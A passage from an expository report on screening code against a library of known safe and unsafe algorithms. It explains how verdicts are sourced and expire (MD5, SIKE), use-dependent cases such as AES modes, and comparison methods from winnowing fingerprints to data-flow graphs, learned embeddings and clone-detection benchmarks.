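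An entry for an algorithm should match any implementation of it, and its author has to decide how much detail to demand. The follow-up compared four levels of detail:

| Pattern | Average precision | Implementations missed | Methods ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, loose | 13% | 18 | 72% |
| Names, stricter | 28% | 131 | 90% |
| Main structural features | 71% | 99 | 97% |
| Detailed structure, from the earlier study | 77% | 239 | 97.5% |

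The last row covers six algorithms and the others cover seven. Patterns that require more detail are generally more precise but miss more implementations. The choice of feature also matters. The patterns for the main structural features were far more precise than the stricter name patterns and missed fewer implementations. They take more work to write than a list of keywords but less than the detailed patterns.

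An entry for a whole class, such as a class signature for secret ciphers, can match algorithms that nobody has catalogued. It is harder to give the whole class one verdict, which works if the structure that defines the class also causes the property being judged. Bubble Sort, insertion sort and selection sort are all slow because they compare items inside nested loops, so "too slow for long lists" fits all three. A single verdict does not work for RC4 and ChaCha20, because their security depends on details that their shared class signature leaves out.

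### Where verdicts come from

An "unsafe" label is usually based on a published attack or an incident that harmed people. This evidence is fairly easy to check, since a sceptic can repeat the attack. A "safe" label is weaker because it is based on either a proof or a search that found no flaws.

In cryptography, a proof of security nearly always rests on an assumption. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST has chosen algorithms to withstand quantum computers. NIST encouraged designers to prove their schemes secure, provided they stated clearly which mathematical problems they assumed to be hard. For ML-KEM, these are mainly lattice problems. The report describes ML-KEM as "believed" to meet the formal definition of security. If somebody found a fast way to solve those problems, the proof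 would still be valid but would no longer guarantee that ML-KEM is secure.

NIST looked for a second method of agreeing on keys that relied on a different kind of problem, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not defeat both methods. In March 2025 it chose a scheme called HQC. A screener could take a similar precaution by recording the assumption behind each "safe" label. If an assumption failed, a search of the library would then find every entry that relied on it.

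An entry should also help the person who reads the match. In the program comprehension experiment mentioned earlier, Neumüller and colleagues gave half of 56 participants code with comments that named each algorithm and linked to its Wikipedia article. They scored about 23% higher on questions and repairs but were no faster. An entry that gives a reason for its verdict and links to the evidence would plausibly help readers in the same way.

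### How "safe" labels expire

MD5 lost its good reputation slowly enough that anyone reviewing a library's entries once a year would have had plenty of warning. Ronald Rivest designed it in 1991, and it became a standard choice for digital signatures and for checking downloads. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in its central component and advised people to plan for a replacement. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced a collision, two different messages with the same MD5 fingerprint. Four years later another team used collisions to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust.

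SIKE was broken much faster. It uses isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves, to let two parties agree on a secret key. Its underlying protocol, SIDH, dates from 2011. NIST's competition closed to new entries in November 2017, and SIKE survived three rounds of public analysis before NIST advanced it to a fourth on 5 July 2022. Twenty-five days later, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the secret key.

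The attack was far faster than any known before. According to slides that Castryck and Decru (2023) presented under the same title, the best earlier general attack on an ordinary computer took roughly as many steps as the fourth root of *p*, a prime fixed by the design. In the smallest official version of SIKE, *p* is 434 bits long, so that attack would have needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Castryck and Decru's program took about ten minutes on a single processor core. Larger versions would not have helped much, as the attack took only about 2, 8 and 20 hours on them (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it.

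NIST had kept SIKE in the competition but had not approved it, so a careful library would have listed it as "under review". Still, few algorithms outside cryptography receive as much expert scrutiny as SIKE did, and a "safe" label based on less scrutiny should probably carry less weight. Yearly reviews are also not enough, because a library that had checked SIKE in early July could have called it safe for another eleven months. The library's maintainers need to follow new attacks as researchers publish them, much as antivirus companies update their malware rules.

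A changed verdict should also apply only to the schemes that the evidence covers. The attack on SIDH relies heavily on extra points that the two parties send each other. Schemes that use isogenies without sending such points need their own assessment, because the attack doesn't justify marking the whole class unsafe. "Safe" labels shouldn't be extended to a whole class either. HQC and a rival called BIKE both rely on error-correcting codes, but Alagic and colleagues report that NIST had more confidence in the security of HQC.

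### Verdicts that depend on use

Some algorithms are safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. MD5 is unsafe for signatures because an attacker can create a harmless and a harmful document with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and attach the signature to the harmful one. But MD5 can still detect accidental damage to a file, because such damage is very unlikely to leave the hash unchanged.

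AES is a sound cipher that programs can easily use badly. A message longer than 16 bytes takes up several blocks, and the program needs a rule, called a mode, for handling them. Here are three, where *P*ᵢ is the *i*-th block of the message, *C*ᵢ its encrypted form, *E* is AES with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit:

```
ECB:      C[i] = E(P[i])
CBC:      C[i] = E(P[i] ⊕ C[i−1])
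Counter:  C[i] = P[i] ⊕ E(start + i)
```

Suppose a company encrypts its payroll with AES in ECB mode, and each salary fills one block. If Ann and Ben earn the same amount, their encrypted blocks are identical, so Ann can find everyone on her salary by looking for copies of her own block. If she can edit the file, she can also give herself a rise by pasting her manager's block over hers. She can do both without the key and without breaking AES.

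CBC hides these repetitions by mixing each block with the previous encrypted block, starting with a random value. Counter mode hides them by encrypting a different number for each block, but it fails if a program uses the same key and starting number for two messages. Combining the two encrypted messages with ⊕ then cancels out the AES part and leaves *P* ⊕ *P*′, a mixture of the two originals that an attacker can often separate. So AES in counter mode is safe only if the program never reuses a starting number with the same key, and the code may not show whether it does.

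The patterns have to reflect these distinctions. A simple pattern for ECB would match a loop that encrypts one block after another. If it used wildcards as freely as the prime-factors pattern does, it would also match CBC, because a wildcard would skip the step that mixes in the previous block. Searching for the word "ECB" would miss some programs, because a Java program that asks the standard library for "AES" without naming a mode normally gets ECB.

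In the toy library, MD5 and AES had one label each. With the use and the reason included, they need at least four entries:

| Algorithm | Use | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | signatures and certificates | unsafe | researchers have produced collisions since 2004 |
| MD5 | detecting accidental damage | safe | nobody is trying to cause a collision |
| AES in ECB mode | keeping longer messages secret | unsafe | equal blocks stay equal after encryption |
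| AES in counter mode | keeping messages secret, with a new starting number each time | safe | no practical attack known |

Each "safe" entry should also include the date of its last review. When a label changes, the screener has to recheck the programs that passed under the old one, so it needs a record of which entry each program matched. For example, a program that used SIKE needed a new verdict at the end of July 2022, even though its code had not changed.

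## How a new algorithm is compared with the library

The screener has to find the library entry most similar to a new algorithm. Comparison methods differ mainly in how much surface detail they ignore. As with patterns, ignoring more detail helps the screener recognise rewritten code but raises the risk of confusing different algorithms. Methods that ignore more detail also usually take more time.

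### Exact hashing

The simplest method is to store a hash of each known program, made with a function such as SHA-256. The software hashes the new program and looks the result up in a table, which takes about as long for a hundred entries as for a hundred million. Different programs practically never share a SHA-256 hash, so a match means an exact copy. But changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that two programs are nearly identical.

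The software can match code despite some edits by removing details before it hashes. If it deletes spaces and comments from source code, type 1 clones get the same hash. If it also replaces every variable name with "V", renamed copies do too. In compiled code, it can hash only the operations, such as "add" or "jump", and leave out the memory addresses and the processor's storage slots. *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (Valenzuela and Kinder, 2026) uses hashes of this kind to remove pairs of functions that would make a test too easy.

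Exact hashing is also a useful first step before slower methods. *BinSAFE* (Capozzi, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking firmware, the software built into devices. The system stores ordinary hashes alongside more elaborate descriptions, so it immediately recognises programs it has already analysed and spends its time on the others.

### Fingerprints from winnowing

A hash of a whole file is no help when somebody copies an RC4 routine into a larger program. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, solve this by hashing many short, overlapping pieces and keeping only some of the hashes, which they call fingerprints. Moss, a widely used service for finding plagiarism in programming assignments, works this way. The steps are:

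1. Remove details that should not matter, such as spaces and variable names.
2. Hash every run of *k* consecutive symbols.
3. Slide a window along the list of hashes, *w* at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, keep the one further right.

Schleimer and colleagues' example is the line "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes the 21 letters "adorunrunrunadorunrun". With *k* = 5 there are 17 runs: "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and so on. Here are some made-up hashes for them, with the ones that winnowing keeps when *w* = 4:

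```
hashes:  61 35 52 20 93 44 20 93 12 80 71 29 61 35 52 20 93
kept:             20       20    12       29          20
```

The first window contains 61, 35, 52 and 20, so the software keeps 20. The next two windows contain the same 20, so they add no new fingerprint. The 14 windows produce five fingerprints in all.

Winnowing is certain to find a match if two texts share a run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 symbols. A run that long contains *w* consecutive pieces of length *k*, which fill a whole window. The window holds the same hashes in both texts, and the software uses only those hashes to choose which one to keep, so it keeps the same one in both. In the example, the guarantee covers shared runs of eight letters or more. The nine letters "adorunrun" appear twice, and both copies begin with the window 61, 35, 52, 20, so both produce the fingerprint 20.

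Simpler rules have no such guarantee. If the software kept every fourth hash, one extra character at the start of a file would shift all the positions, and the old and new versions might have no fingerprints in common. Another rule keeps every hash divisible by a fixed number. Schleimer and colleagues tried this with 50 on half a million web pages and found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprints.

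Winnowing also needs little storage and computation. On random data, it keeps a fraction 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes. This is because two neighbouring windows together cover *w* + 1 hashes, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one of the two ends. Otherwise, both windows contain it. With *w* = 100, the formula gives 1.98%, and the fraction measured on the web pages was 1.99%. The hashing is fast because the software can update each hash from the previous one by removing the first symbol's contribution and adding the new symbol's.

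Moving a block of code or adding code elsewhere leaves most fingerprints unchanged. Replacing variable names with "V" would give the renamed RC4 the same fingerprints as the original. But changing at least one symbol in every run of *k* symbols would remove every match, and a programmer who rewrote MD5 from its specification could easily do this without trying.

If *k* is too small, the software matches phrases that any two programs might share, such as the opening of a loop. If *k* is too large, the software misses copied code that somebody has cut into short pieces and rearranged.

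### From fingerprints to a score

Suppose the library's entry for RC4 has eight fingerprints, a new program has nine, and they share six. Together they have 8 + 9 − 6 = 11 different fingerprints. The usual score, called Jaccard similarity, is the number shared divided by the number in either set:

6 / 11 ≈ 0.55

This score is misleading when the two programs differ greatly in size. A program with 400 fingerprints, including all eight from RC4, scores only 8/400 = 0.02 although it contains the whole cipher. Since RC4 is no safer inside a large program, a better measure for a denylist is usually containment, the share of the entry's fingerprints that appear in the program. Containment is 8/8 = 1 for the large program and 6/8 = 0.75 for the small one.

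Fuzzy hashing, a related technique, reduces a file to a short code designed so that similar files have similar codes. Analysts have long used it to group malware. Fan, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EXHIB*, a benchmark for tools that compare compiled functions, note that fuzzy hashes of raw bytes can be too sensitive to small changes. Compiled code is especially hard to compare by text or bytes, because compiling the same source for a different processor can change almost every instruction.

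### Data-flow graphs and AlgoProphet

A data-flow graph shows which operations a program performs and where each one gets its inputs. In the graph of a² + b², for example, *a* and *b* each lead to a squaring operation, and both squares lead to an addition.

The graph handles all four edits to the right-angled triangle function described earlier. It omits names and intermediate variables, and dead code forms a separate part that the search can ignore. Swapping the two squares makes no difference if the software treats the inputs of an addition as interchangeable.

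The same calculation can still produce different graphs if programmers choose different operations, so the software first puts the graphs into a standard form. Rafael, in *AlgoProphet*, describes a tool that does this for compiled arithmetic. It works in four steps:

1. **Translation.** An analysis program called Binary Ninja converts machine instructions into a simpler language in which each variable receives a value only once. This makes it easy to trace where a value came from.
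2. **Normalisation.** AlgoProphet replaces *a* − *b* with *a* + (−1 × *b*), because the order of the inputs matters in a subtraction but not in an addition. It also merges different ways of using memory into a single "load" operation.
3. **Matching.** The tool searches the resulting graph for each of the smaller graphs in its library.
4. **Labelling.** It tags the place where it found a match and can give the variables more meaningful names.

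To add an entry, a user selects the important instructions in an example program and removes any nonessential parts of the graph. In Rafael's example, which sums a list of numbers, the graph first included an addition with the constant 4, probably because each number took up four bytes. A program with eight-byte numbers would not have matched, so the user deletes that part.

The matching step can be slow because the software has to pair each operation in the pattern with one in the program so that all the connections agree. For a pattern of ten operations and a function of 200, there are nearly 10²³ possible pairings. Most are easy to rule out, since an addition cannot match a multiplication, but no known method is fast in every case.

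Many tools therefore use approximate matching. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) describes two common approaches, greedy and backtracking. A greedy search starts with the most obvious pairs and builds outwards without revising them, so an early mistake leads to errors in later matches. A backtracking search can undo a pairing and try another, which is slower but often more accurate.

AlgoProphet requires the graphs to match exactly, and Rafael acknowledges that a small difference introduced by a compiler can prevent a match. The tool is a prototype that works best on short expressions and simple loops over lists. Rafael suggests recognising larger algorithms by finding several such pieces close together. This might work for a rewritten MD5, because each step combines a few additions with a bit rotation, which most programmers would write in much the same way. Meijer and colleagues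 note that a data-flow graph also cannot show which branch a program takes.

### Learned vectors

Researchers can train a neural network to learn from examples which differences between functions to ignore, instead of writing rules for this themselves. The network turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in space, and places similar functions close together. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the use of such a tool into three stages: computing the embeddings, ranking the stored functions by closeness to the new one, and having a person check the top results.

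Training examples are easy to produce. Researchers compile the same source code for different processors, using different compilers and settings, and label the resulting versions of each function as matching pairs. Functions compiled from different source code serve as non-matching pairs.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, *u* and *v*, and ignores their lengths:

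cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

During training, a formula called a contrastive loss penalises the network for putting matching functions too far apart or non-matching functions too close together. The network adjusts its settings to reduce the total penalty. A common version for a single pair is:

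*L* = (1 − *y*) *D*² + *y* max(0, *m* − *D*)²

Here *D* is the distance between the two vectors, often 1 minus their cosine similarity. The label *y* is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a non-matching pair, so only one half of the formula applies to each pair. The margin *m* is the distance beyond which training stops pushing non-matching functions apart. *Polyp Matching Using Deep Learning* (2026), which applies this kind of loss to medical images, uses a margin of 0.5, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees.

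Suppose two compiled versions of AES have a similarity of 0.8. Their distance is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, and the network should move them closer. If AES and DES have a similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3. With a margin of 0.5, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, and the network should move them apart. If their similarity were 0.3, the penalty would be zero.

Many newer tools compare each function with a whole batch at once. Valenzuela and Kinder use a loss called InfoNCE, which for a function *a* and its matching partner *b* is:

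*L* = −log( exp(*s*(*a*, *b*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*a*, *c*)/τ) )

Here *s* is the similarity, and the sum runs over *b* and all the other functions in the batch. The loss is small when *b* is much closer to *a* than the other functions are. Lowering τ, the "temperature", puts more emphasis on the wrong candidates closest to *a*. Valenzuela and Kinder used batches of 8,192 pairs.

The training labels are a limitation for screening because they treat two pieces of code as different unless both were compiled from the same source, even if they implement the same algorithm. If a batch contained two independently written versions of AES, this loss would train the network to treat them as different. The network learns how compilers change code, but this training does little to teach it the different ways people write the same algorithm.

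One of Valenzuela and Kinder's results fits this concern. They added information about the other functions that each function calls to the vectors from two existing tools, CLAP and jTrans. CLAP then ranked the correct match first among 1,999 candidates 87% of the time, up from 76%, and jTrans improved from 58% to 82%. But the original vectors worked better for predicting functions' names, a task that depends more on what a function is for.

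The main advantage of learned vectors is speed. The software computes the library's vectors in advance, and each comparison then takes only a few hundred multiplications and additions. The network can instead take both functions together and compare them part by part. *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (2019) reports that this was more accurate in its tests than computing separate vectors. But the network has to run again for every pair, so searching a million entries takes a million runs.

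Most of these tools compare single functions, but a screener often has a whole program. Capozzi and colleagues' system starts with the most similar pair of functions in two programs, then tries to match the functions they call or that call them, and continues until the similarity falls too low. The score for the two programs is the average similarity of the matched functions multiplied by the share of each program that was matched, averaged over the two. For example, if the matched functions have an average similarity of 0.9 and make up 80% of one program and 40% of the other, the average share is 60% and the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

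### Running both programs on the same inputs

The methods so far examine the code. A tester can also ignore the code and run two programs on the same inputs to see whether the results agree. This works however much the code has been rewritten, even in another programming language, as long as the program still computes the same function.

One of Fan and colleagues' test cases shows why this is useful. They collected solutions to programming contests, including a problem about trains that stop at every station on a line. A passenger travels from station *x* to station *y*, and the program must say whether the train stops at *z* on the way. These are two of the solutions, rewritten in Python:

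```python
def walk(x, y, z):                 # visit each station in turn
    station, found = x, False
    while True:
        if station == z:
            found = True
        if station == y:
            return found
        station += 1 if x < y else -1

def compare(x, y, z):              # compare the positions
    return x < z < y or y < z < x
```

The two programs share almost no structure. HermesSim, a tool that compares graphs of operations, scored them lowest of all the matching pairs in the collection. But testing them on a few journeys would suggest at once that they do the same thing.

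The contest allows at most 100 stations, and the three in each input must all be different, so a tester could try all 970,200 combinations and find that the programs always agree. But outside the contest's rules they aren't equivalent. If *z* is the same station as *y*, `walk` returns true and `compare` returns false. That difference matters only if someone will use such an input.

For most algorithms, as with AES, the tester can only try a sample of the possible inputs. If a program disagrees with a known one on one input in a million, a thousand random tests would miss the difference 99.9% of the time, and the tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

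Ciphers are a special case. A program that encrypts even one randomly chosen block exactly as AES would almost certainly contains AES, because the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. But as in EMOC, a near miss in the output looks like any other mismatch, so the comparison would not connect DES with a version that has one constant changed.

This method is also hard to automate. The tester has to work out what inputs each program takes and in what order, such as whether a cipher takes the key or the message first. Some tools avoid part of this problem by recording what happens inside a program as it runs, such as which parts of memory it uses. Capozzi and colleagues say that methods which run or simulate code generally work well on disguised programs but take a lot of time and effort. Shi and colleagues left such methods out of their study because they are too slow for large collections.

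### How well current tools work on compiled code

Fan and colleagues tested nine tools on five collections of compiled functions. Four of the collections cover ordinary open-source software, firmware, malware, and code that they obfuscated, or disguised. For these, they produced several versions of each function from the same source. The fifth collection contains 4,165 solutions to programming contests, all of which had passed the contest's own tests. Two solutions count as a match if they solve the same problem.

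The main measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Perfect scoring gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows how often the closest function was a correct match.

| Tool | What it compares | AUC, recompiled | AUC, disguised | AUC, independently written | Correct match first, independently written |
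|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | raw bytes, by fuzzy hashing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 27% |
| Asm2Vec | instructions, as text | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 17% |
| SAFE | instructions, as text | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 30% |
| Trex | instructions, with records of running code | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 34% |
| Gemini | graph of jumps between blocks of code | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 33% |
| HermesSim | graph of operations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 21% |

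The "recompiled" column covers open-source functions compiled for different processors, with different compilers and settings. FCatalog's result there covers a wide range, with an AUC of 0.99 when only the compiler version changed but 0.44, which is worse than guessing, when the processor changed.

HermesSim was almost perfect on recompiled and disguised code, but its AUC fell to 0.70 on independently written code. Its graph removes details that compilers tend to change and keeps the structure that the programmer chose, and that structure differs between `walk` and `compare`. The tools also trained on only 2,322 functions from the contest collection, compared with 1.25 million from open-source software. The small training set is probably not the main reason for the drop, since HermesSim scored at least 0.95 on the malware collection after training on 3,669 functions.

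Fan and colleagues think that Trex did well on the contest solutions because it learns from records of running code. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since SAFE and Gemini had slightly higher AUCs without running any code. Even the best tool put a correct match first only about a third of the time. The task may also have been easier than real screening, because the tools could have seen other solutions to the same problems during training.

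Shi and colleagues tested how well nine tools, some of them the same as before, find one function among many. Their first collection, BinAtlas, contains 7.3 million functions compiled in 320 ways. For each of 1,000 functions, a tool had to find another version of it among 10,000 or 100,000 functions. The table shows how often each tool ranked the correct match first.

| Tool | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 100,000 | Pool of 100,000, with inlining |
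|---|---|---|---|
| DeJina | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| HermesSim | 89% | 83% | 75% |
| GMN | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Gemini | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| SAFE | 6% | 5% | 3% |

DeJina, which Shi and colleagues built for the study, translates compiled code back into something like source code and then uses a language model to compute the vectors. GMN compares two graphs together.

SAFE had the highest AUC on the contest solutions but was nearly useless here. The data and training were different, but AUC can also make a tool look better at searching than it is. With an AUC of 0.86, about 14% of non-matching functions score higher than a typical match. In a pool of 10,000, that would put about 1,400 wrong functions ahead of the right one. A screener with a large library should therefore pay more attention to how often the right entry comes first than to AUC.

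Inlining, in the last column, means that a compiler copies the code of one function into another that calls it. Two versions of the same function can contain very different code if the compiler inlined different functions in each. In a test that varied only the compiler's optimisation settings, differences in inlining affected 33% of all the functions but more than 80% of those that HermesSim and DeJina failed to find.

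HermesSim and DeJina often failed on different functions. When Shi and colleagues looked more closely at the mistakes, they found 47 functions that both tools missed, 44 that only HermesSim missed and 31 that only DeJina missed. They combined the tools by putting functions that appeared in both tools' lists first, in order of average rank. This helped most when the two tools were about equally good and used different representations. Adding a weaker third tool made the results worse.

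In the last test, which was closest to screening, Shi and colleagues searched for copies of 54 functions with known vulnerabilities among 3.7 million functions from 58 firmware images, made by companies such as Cisco and ASUS. Three experts spent over 300 hours checking candidates and identified 1,442 functions that came from the same source code as one of the 54. On average, 64% of the combined tools' top 25 results were correct, and those results included 76% of the copies. The figures for HermesSim alone were 56% and 68%.

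But the tools often flagged correctly matched functions that were not vulnerable. Shi and colleagues examined 500 of the confirmed copies and found that only 280 were vulnerable. The others included functions that had already been repaired or that predated the flaw. A repair may change only a line or two, so a tool that compares whole functions can barely distinguish the safe version from the unsafe one. The tools were also poor at finding similar flaws in unrelated code. Among 500 highly ranked functions that were not copies, only one had a similar vulnerability.

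After finding a match, a screener therefore needs to check whether the new code has the specific detail that makes the matched entry unsafe. At present, an expert usually does this by comparing the new code with the repair. Shi and colleagues say their preliminary experiments suggest that large language models could do some of the checking, but neither they nor Fan and colleagues included such models in their main tests.

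## Why new designs are missed

The methods described so far all find the library entry that a new algorithm most resembles. This works well for a rewritten version of a known algorithm, but it is much less useful for a new design, for the following reasons:

1. A similarity score measures only how far the new algorithm is from the library's entries, in one representation.
2. The safety of an algorithm depends on what it does in use, and the representation may leave that out.
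3. A novel design is either far from every entry or close to one for reasons unrelated to safety.

So the score gives little information about whether a novel design is safe.

The first premise describes how the software calculates a score, but the second needs an example. ChaCha20 scrambles data with addition, rotation (moving a number's bits round in a circle) and XOR (the bit-by-bit combination ⊕). Suppose a programmer replaces every addition with XOR, perhaps because XOR is simpler to build in hardware. The loops, the order of the steps and the stored constants stay the same, so a search for ChaCha20's constants would still find all of them.

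But the altered cipher is easy to break. Without addition, each output bit is the XOR of a fixed set of input bits. Within a message, the inputs for any two output blocks differ only in a public block number, so anyone can calculate the difference between the blocks. An attacker who learns one block can therefore work out the others without the key. A data-flow graph would show that some operations had changed, but its similarity score would fall just as far after the same number of harmless changes.

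The third premise is the most open to dispute, because closeness is sometimes related to safety. A new sorting method that, like Bubble Sort, compares items inside nested loops is probably slow for the same reason. The score is informative only if safe and unsafe designs tend to score differently. Suppose 100 home-made ciphers arrive, 80 of them weak, and 90% of the weak ciphers and 90% of the sound ones match no known design. Of the 90 unmatched ciphers, 72 are weak, which is still 80%. The screener would be right to distrust an unmatched cipher, but only because most home-made ciphers are weak, which was known before the comparison.

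### Missing entries and missed matches

A screen can miss an unsafe algorithm because its library has no entry for it, or because the software fails to match it to an existing entry. Older scanners have no entry for ML-KEM, so they find nothing in a program that uses it. Neumüller and colleagues' tool had an entry for binary search and still missed most of the binary searches.

The two failures need different remedies. Better matching software would have found more binary searches, but even perfect software can only report that an uncatalogued cipher matches nothing. Which failure is more likely depends on how new the algorithm is:

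| Degree of novelty | Example | What the library contains | Does the stored verdict apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New implementation | MD5 rewritten from its specification | the algorithm itself | yes |
| New member of a known class | a secret cipher built like DES | at most, an entry for the class | only if the whole class deserves one verdict |
| New combination of known parts | AES in an unusual mode | the parts | to the parts, but not necessarily to the whole |
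| New principle | ML-KEM, when the library covers only older methods | nothing relevant | there is no verdict to apply |

The argument above does not apply to new implementations, because the stored verdict fully covers them and the main risk is a missed match.

An algorithm based on a new principle can also resemble a known one in a misleading way. SIKE, a key-agreement method that Castryck and Decru broke in 2022, used elliptic curves, as did methods already in wide use. A screen that checked for elliptic-curve arithmetic might have matched SIKE to one of these methods and labelled it safe. But the security of the older methods depends on a different mathematical problem, and the attack on SIKE did not affect them.

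### Signatures for whole classes

One objection is that a library whose entries describe classes of algorithms can cover ones nobody has catalogued. Meijer and colleagues built their tool to do this, so that it could find secret ciphers in compiled programs. Earlier tools that compared data-flow graphs could follow only code without branches. This was enough to find known algorithms, which contain distinctive sequences of operations, but the structure of a class often appears only after a loop has run several times.

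To follow loops, the tool uses symbolic execution, which means working through a program with symbols such as *x* in place of actual inputs. It has three stages:

1. **Building the graph.** Each instruction adds operations to a data-flow graph. When the software reaches a branch that depends on an unknown input, it follows both paths. If one of them leads back to the same branch, the code is probably a loop, so the software goes round four times and then leaves.
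2. **Simplifying the graph.** The software writes equivalent expressions in the same way. For example, *x* + *x* and a shift of *x* by one binary place both become 2*x*. It also deletes operations that do not affect the result.
3. **Matching.** The software compares the graph with the signature of each class.

DES and many other ciphers belong to a class called Feistel ciphers. They split each block of data into two halves, *L* and *R*, and repeat the following step with a different piece of the key, *K*, each time:

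```
new L = R
new R = L ⊕ F(R, K)
```

The function *F* differs between ciphers, so the signature represents it with wildcards. Because each wildcard stands for a single operation, Meijer and colleagues wrote eight versions of the signature, with *F* as a chain of one to eight operations.

They also wrote signatures for two other classes, shift registers and chained algorithms. A shift register is a row of bits that moves one place at each step, and a new bit, calculated from the others, fills the gap. Chained algorithms, such as MD5 and SHA-256, process data one block at a time and feed each result into the next step.

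The tool recognised ten of the eleven proprietary algorithms in the main test: seven as shift registers, two as Feistel ciphers and one as a chained algorithm. Most of the eleven were once secret, and Meijer and colleagues wrote none of the signatures to fit a particular algorithm. The tool also found most of the cryptography in four programs and libraries from OpenWRT, firmware for internet routers, taking seven to forty minutes on each.

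Across all the tests, the tool missed these ciphers:

| Cipher | Class | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red Pike | Feistel | it uses addition where the signature has XOR |
| RC2 | Feistel | the same |
| Twofish | Feistel | its *F* is longer than eight operations |
| Megamos | shift register | an if-statement controls the register, and the graph does not record this |

Red Pike, once a classified cipher of the British government, was the only one of the eleven that the signature missed. The signature matches XOR, but Red Pike uses addition. This makes little difference to how a Feistel cipher works, because the receiver can undo either operation. Suppose *L* is 1010 in binary (10) and *F* gives 0110 (6). XOR produces 1100, and a second XOR with 0110 restores 1010. Addition produces 16, which wraps around to 0 in four bits, and subtracting 6 wraps back to 10.

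All four are missed matches, since the library had a signature for the right class each time. Adding a version of the Feistel signature that uses addition would fix the misses on Red Pike and RC2. A more general fix, treating addition and XOR as interchangeable everywhere, would give ChaCha20 and its worthless variant the same graph. A general rule for simplifying graphs cannot account for the difference between the two operations being decisive in some places but not others.

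Every algorithm in the test belonged to one of the three classes, so the test could not show what happens when the library lacks the right class. The tool's design relies on algorithms normally fitting one of these classes. Meijer and colleagues say they know of no proprietary cipher in the scientific literature that doesn't, so the assumption is reasonable for the products they had in mind. It is less safe for a screen that must also handle algorithms based on new ideas.

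Even a correct class doesn't determine whether an algorithm is safe, as with RC4 and ChaCha20 earlier. Both matched the signature for chained algorithms, which also covers MD5 and SHA-256, so that class contains two safe and two unsafe entries from the toy library. The tool also matched the AES routine that prepares keys to the Feistel signature, so a screener who had marked Feistel ciphers as unsafe because of DES would have flagged AES.

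It is easy to design a very weak cipher that fits the class. For example, *F* could combine *R* and *K* with XOR and rotate the result by one place. This is a chain of two operations, so the Feistel signature should match it. But the whole cipher consists of XOR and rotation, so it has the same flaw as the altered ChaCha20, however many times it repeats the step. An attacker with one block of a message and its encrypted form can decrypt every other block encrypted with the same key.

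The correct matches are still useful to an analyst, because a tool that locates unknown ciphers can save weeks of reading compiled code. Cryptanalysts have published studies of all ten ciphers that the tool recognised, including practical attacks on several of them, but somebody first had to obtain each cipher's details. The evidence about a cipher's safety comes from studying it once it has been found.

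### Matchers that learn from examples

A trained model might generalise better than hand-written signatures. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* for models that decide whether two pieces of code perform the same task. Researchers usually train and test such models on random samples from one collection, so the training and test sets both contain, for example, programs for calculating Fibonacci numbers. Nine published models tested this way had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.98.

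Kitsios and colleagues tested three of these models on tasks absent from their training. In one test, they trained each model on 22 tasks from BigCloneBench and tested it on a 23rd, repeating this until every task had been left out once. They also trained models on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, and vice versa. SemanticCloneBench pairs answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow. The table gives the F1 scores.

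| Model | What it compares | Familiar tasks | One task left out | Trained on BigCloneBench, tested on the other | Trained on the other, tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| ASTNN | syntax tree | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| CodeGrid | layout, as an image | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

F1 fell by an average of 31 percentage points. Half the pairs in these tests were clones, so a program that answered "clone" every time would score 0.67, while the models averaged 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. When they moved from BigCloneBench to the Stack Overflow answers, all three models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

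Some of the drop may have other causes, since the two collections also differ in style and in how their makers chose the pairs. The test with one task left out avoids this problem, and it showed an average drop of 19 points.

The scores of three general language models fell much less. Kitsios and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 one example of a clone and one of a non-clone before each question. When the examples came from a different task, F1 fell by only 3 percentage points on average. But the scores were modest even with examples from the same task, between 0.63 and 0.70. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well score higher.

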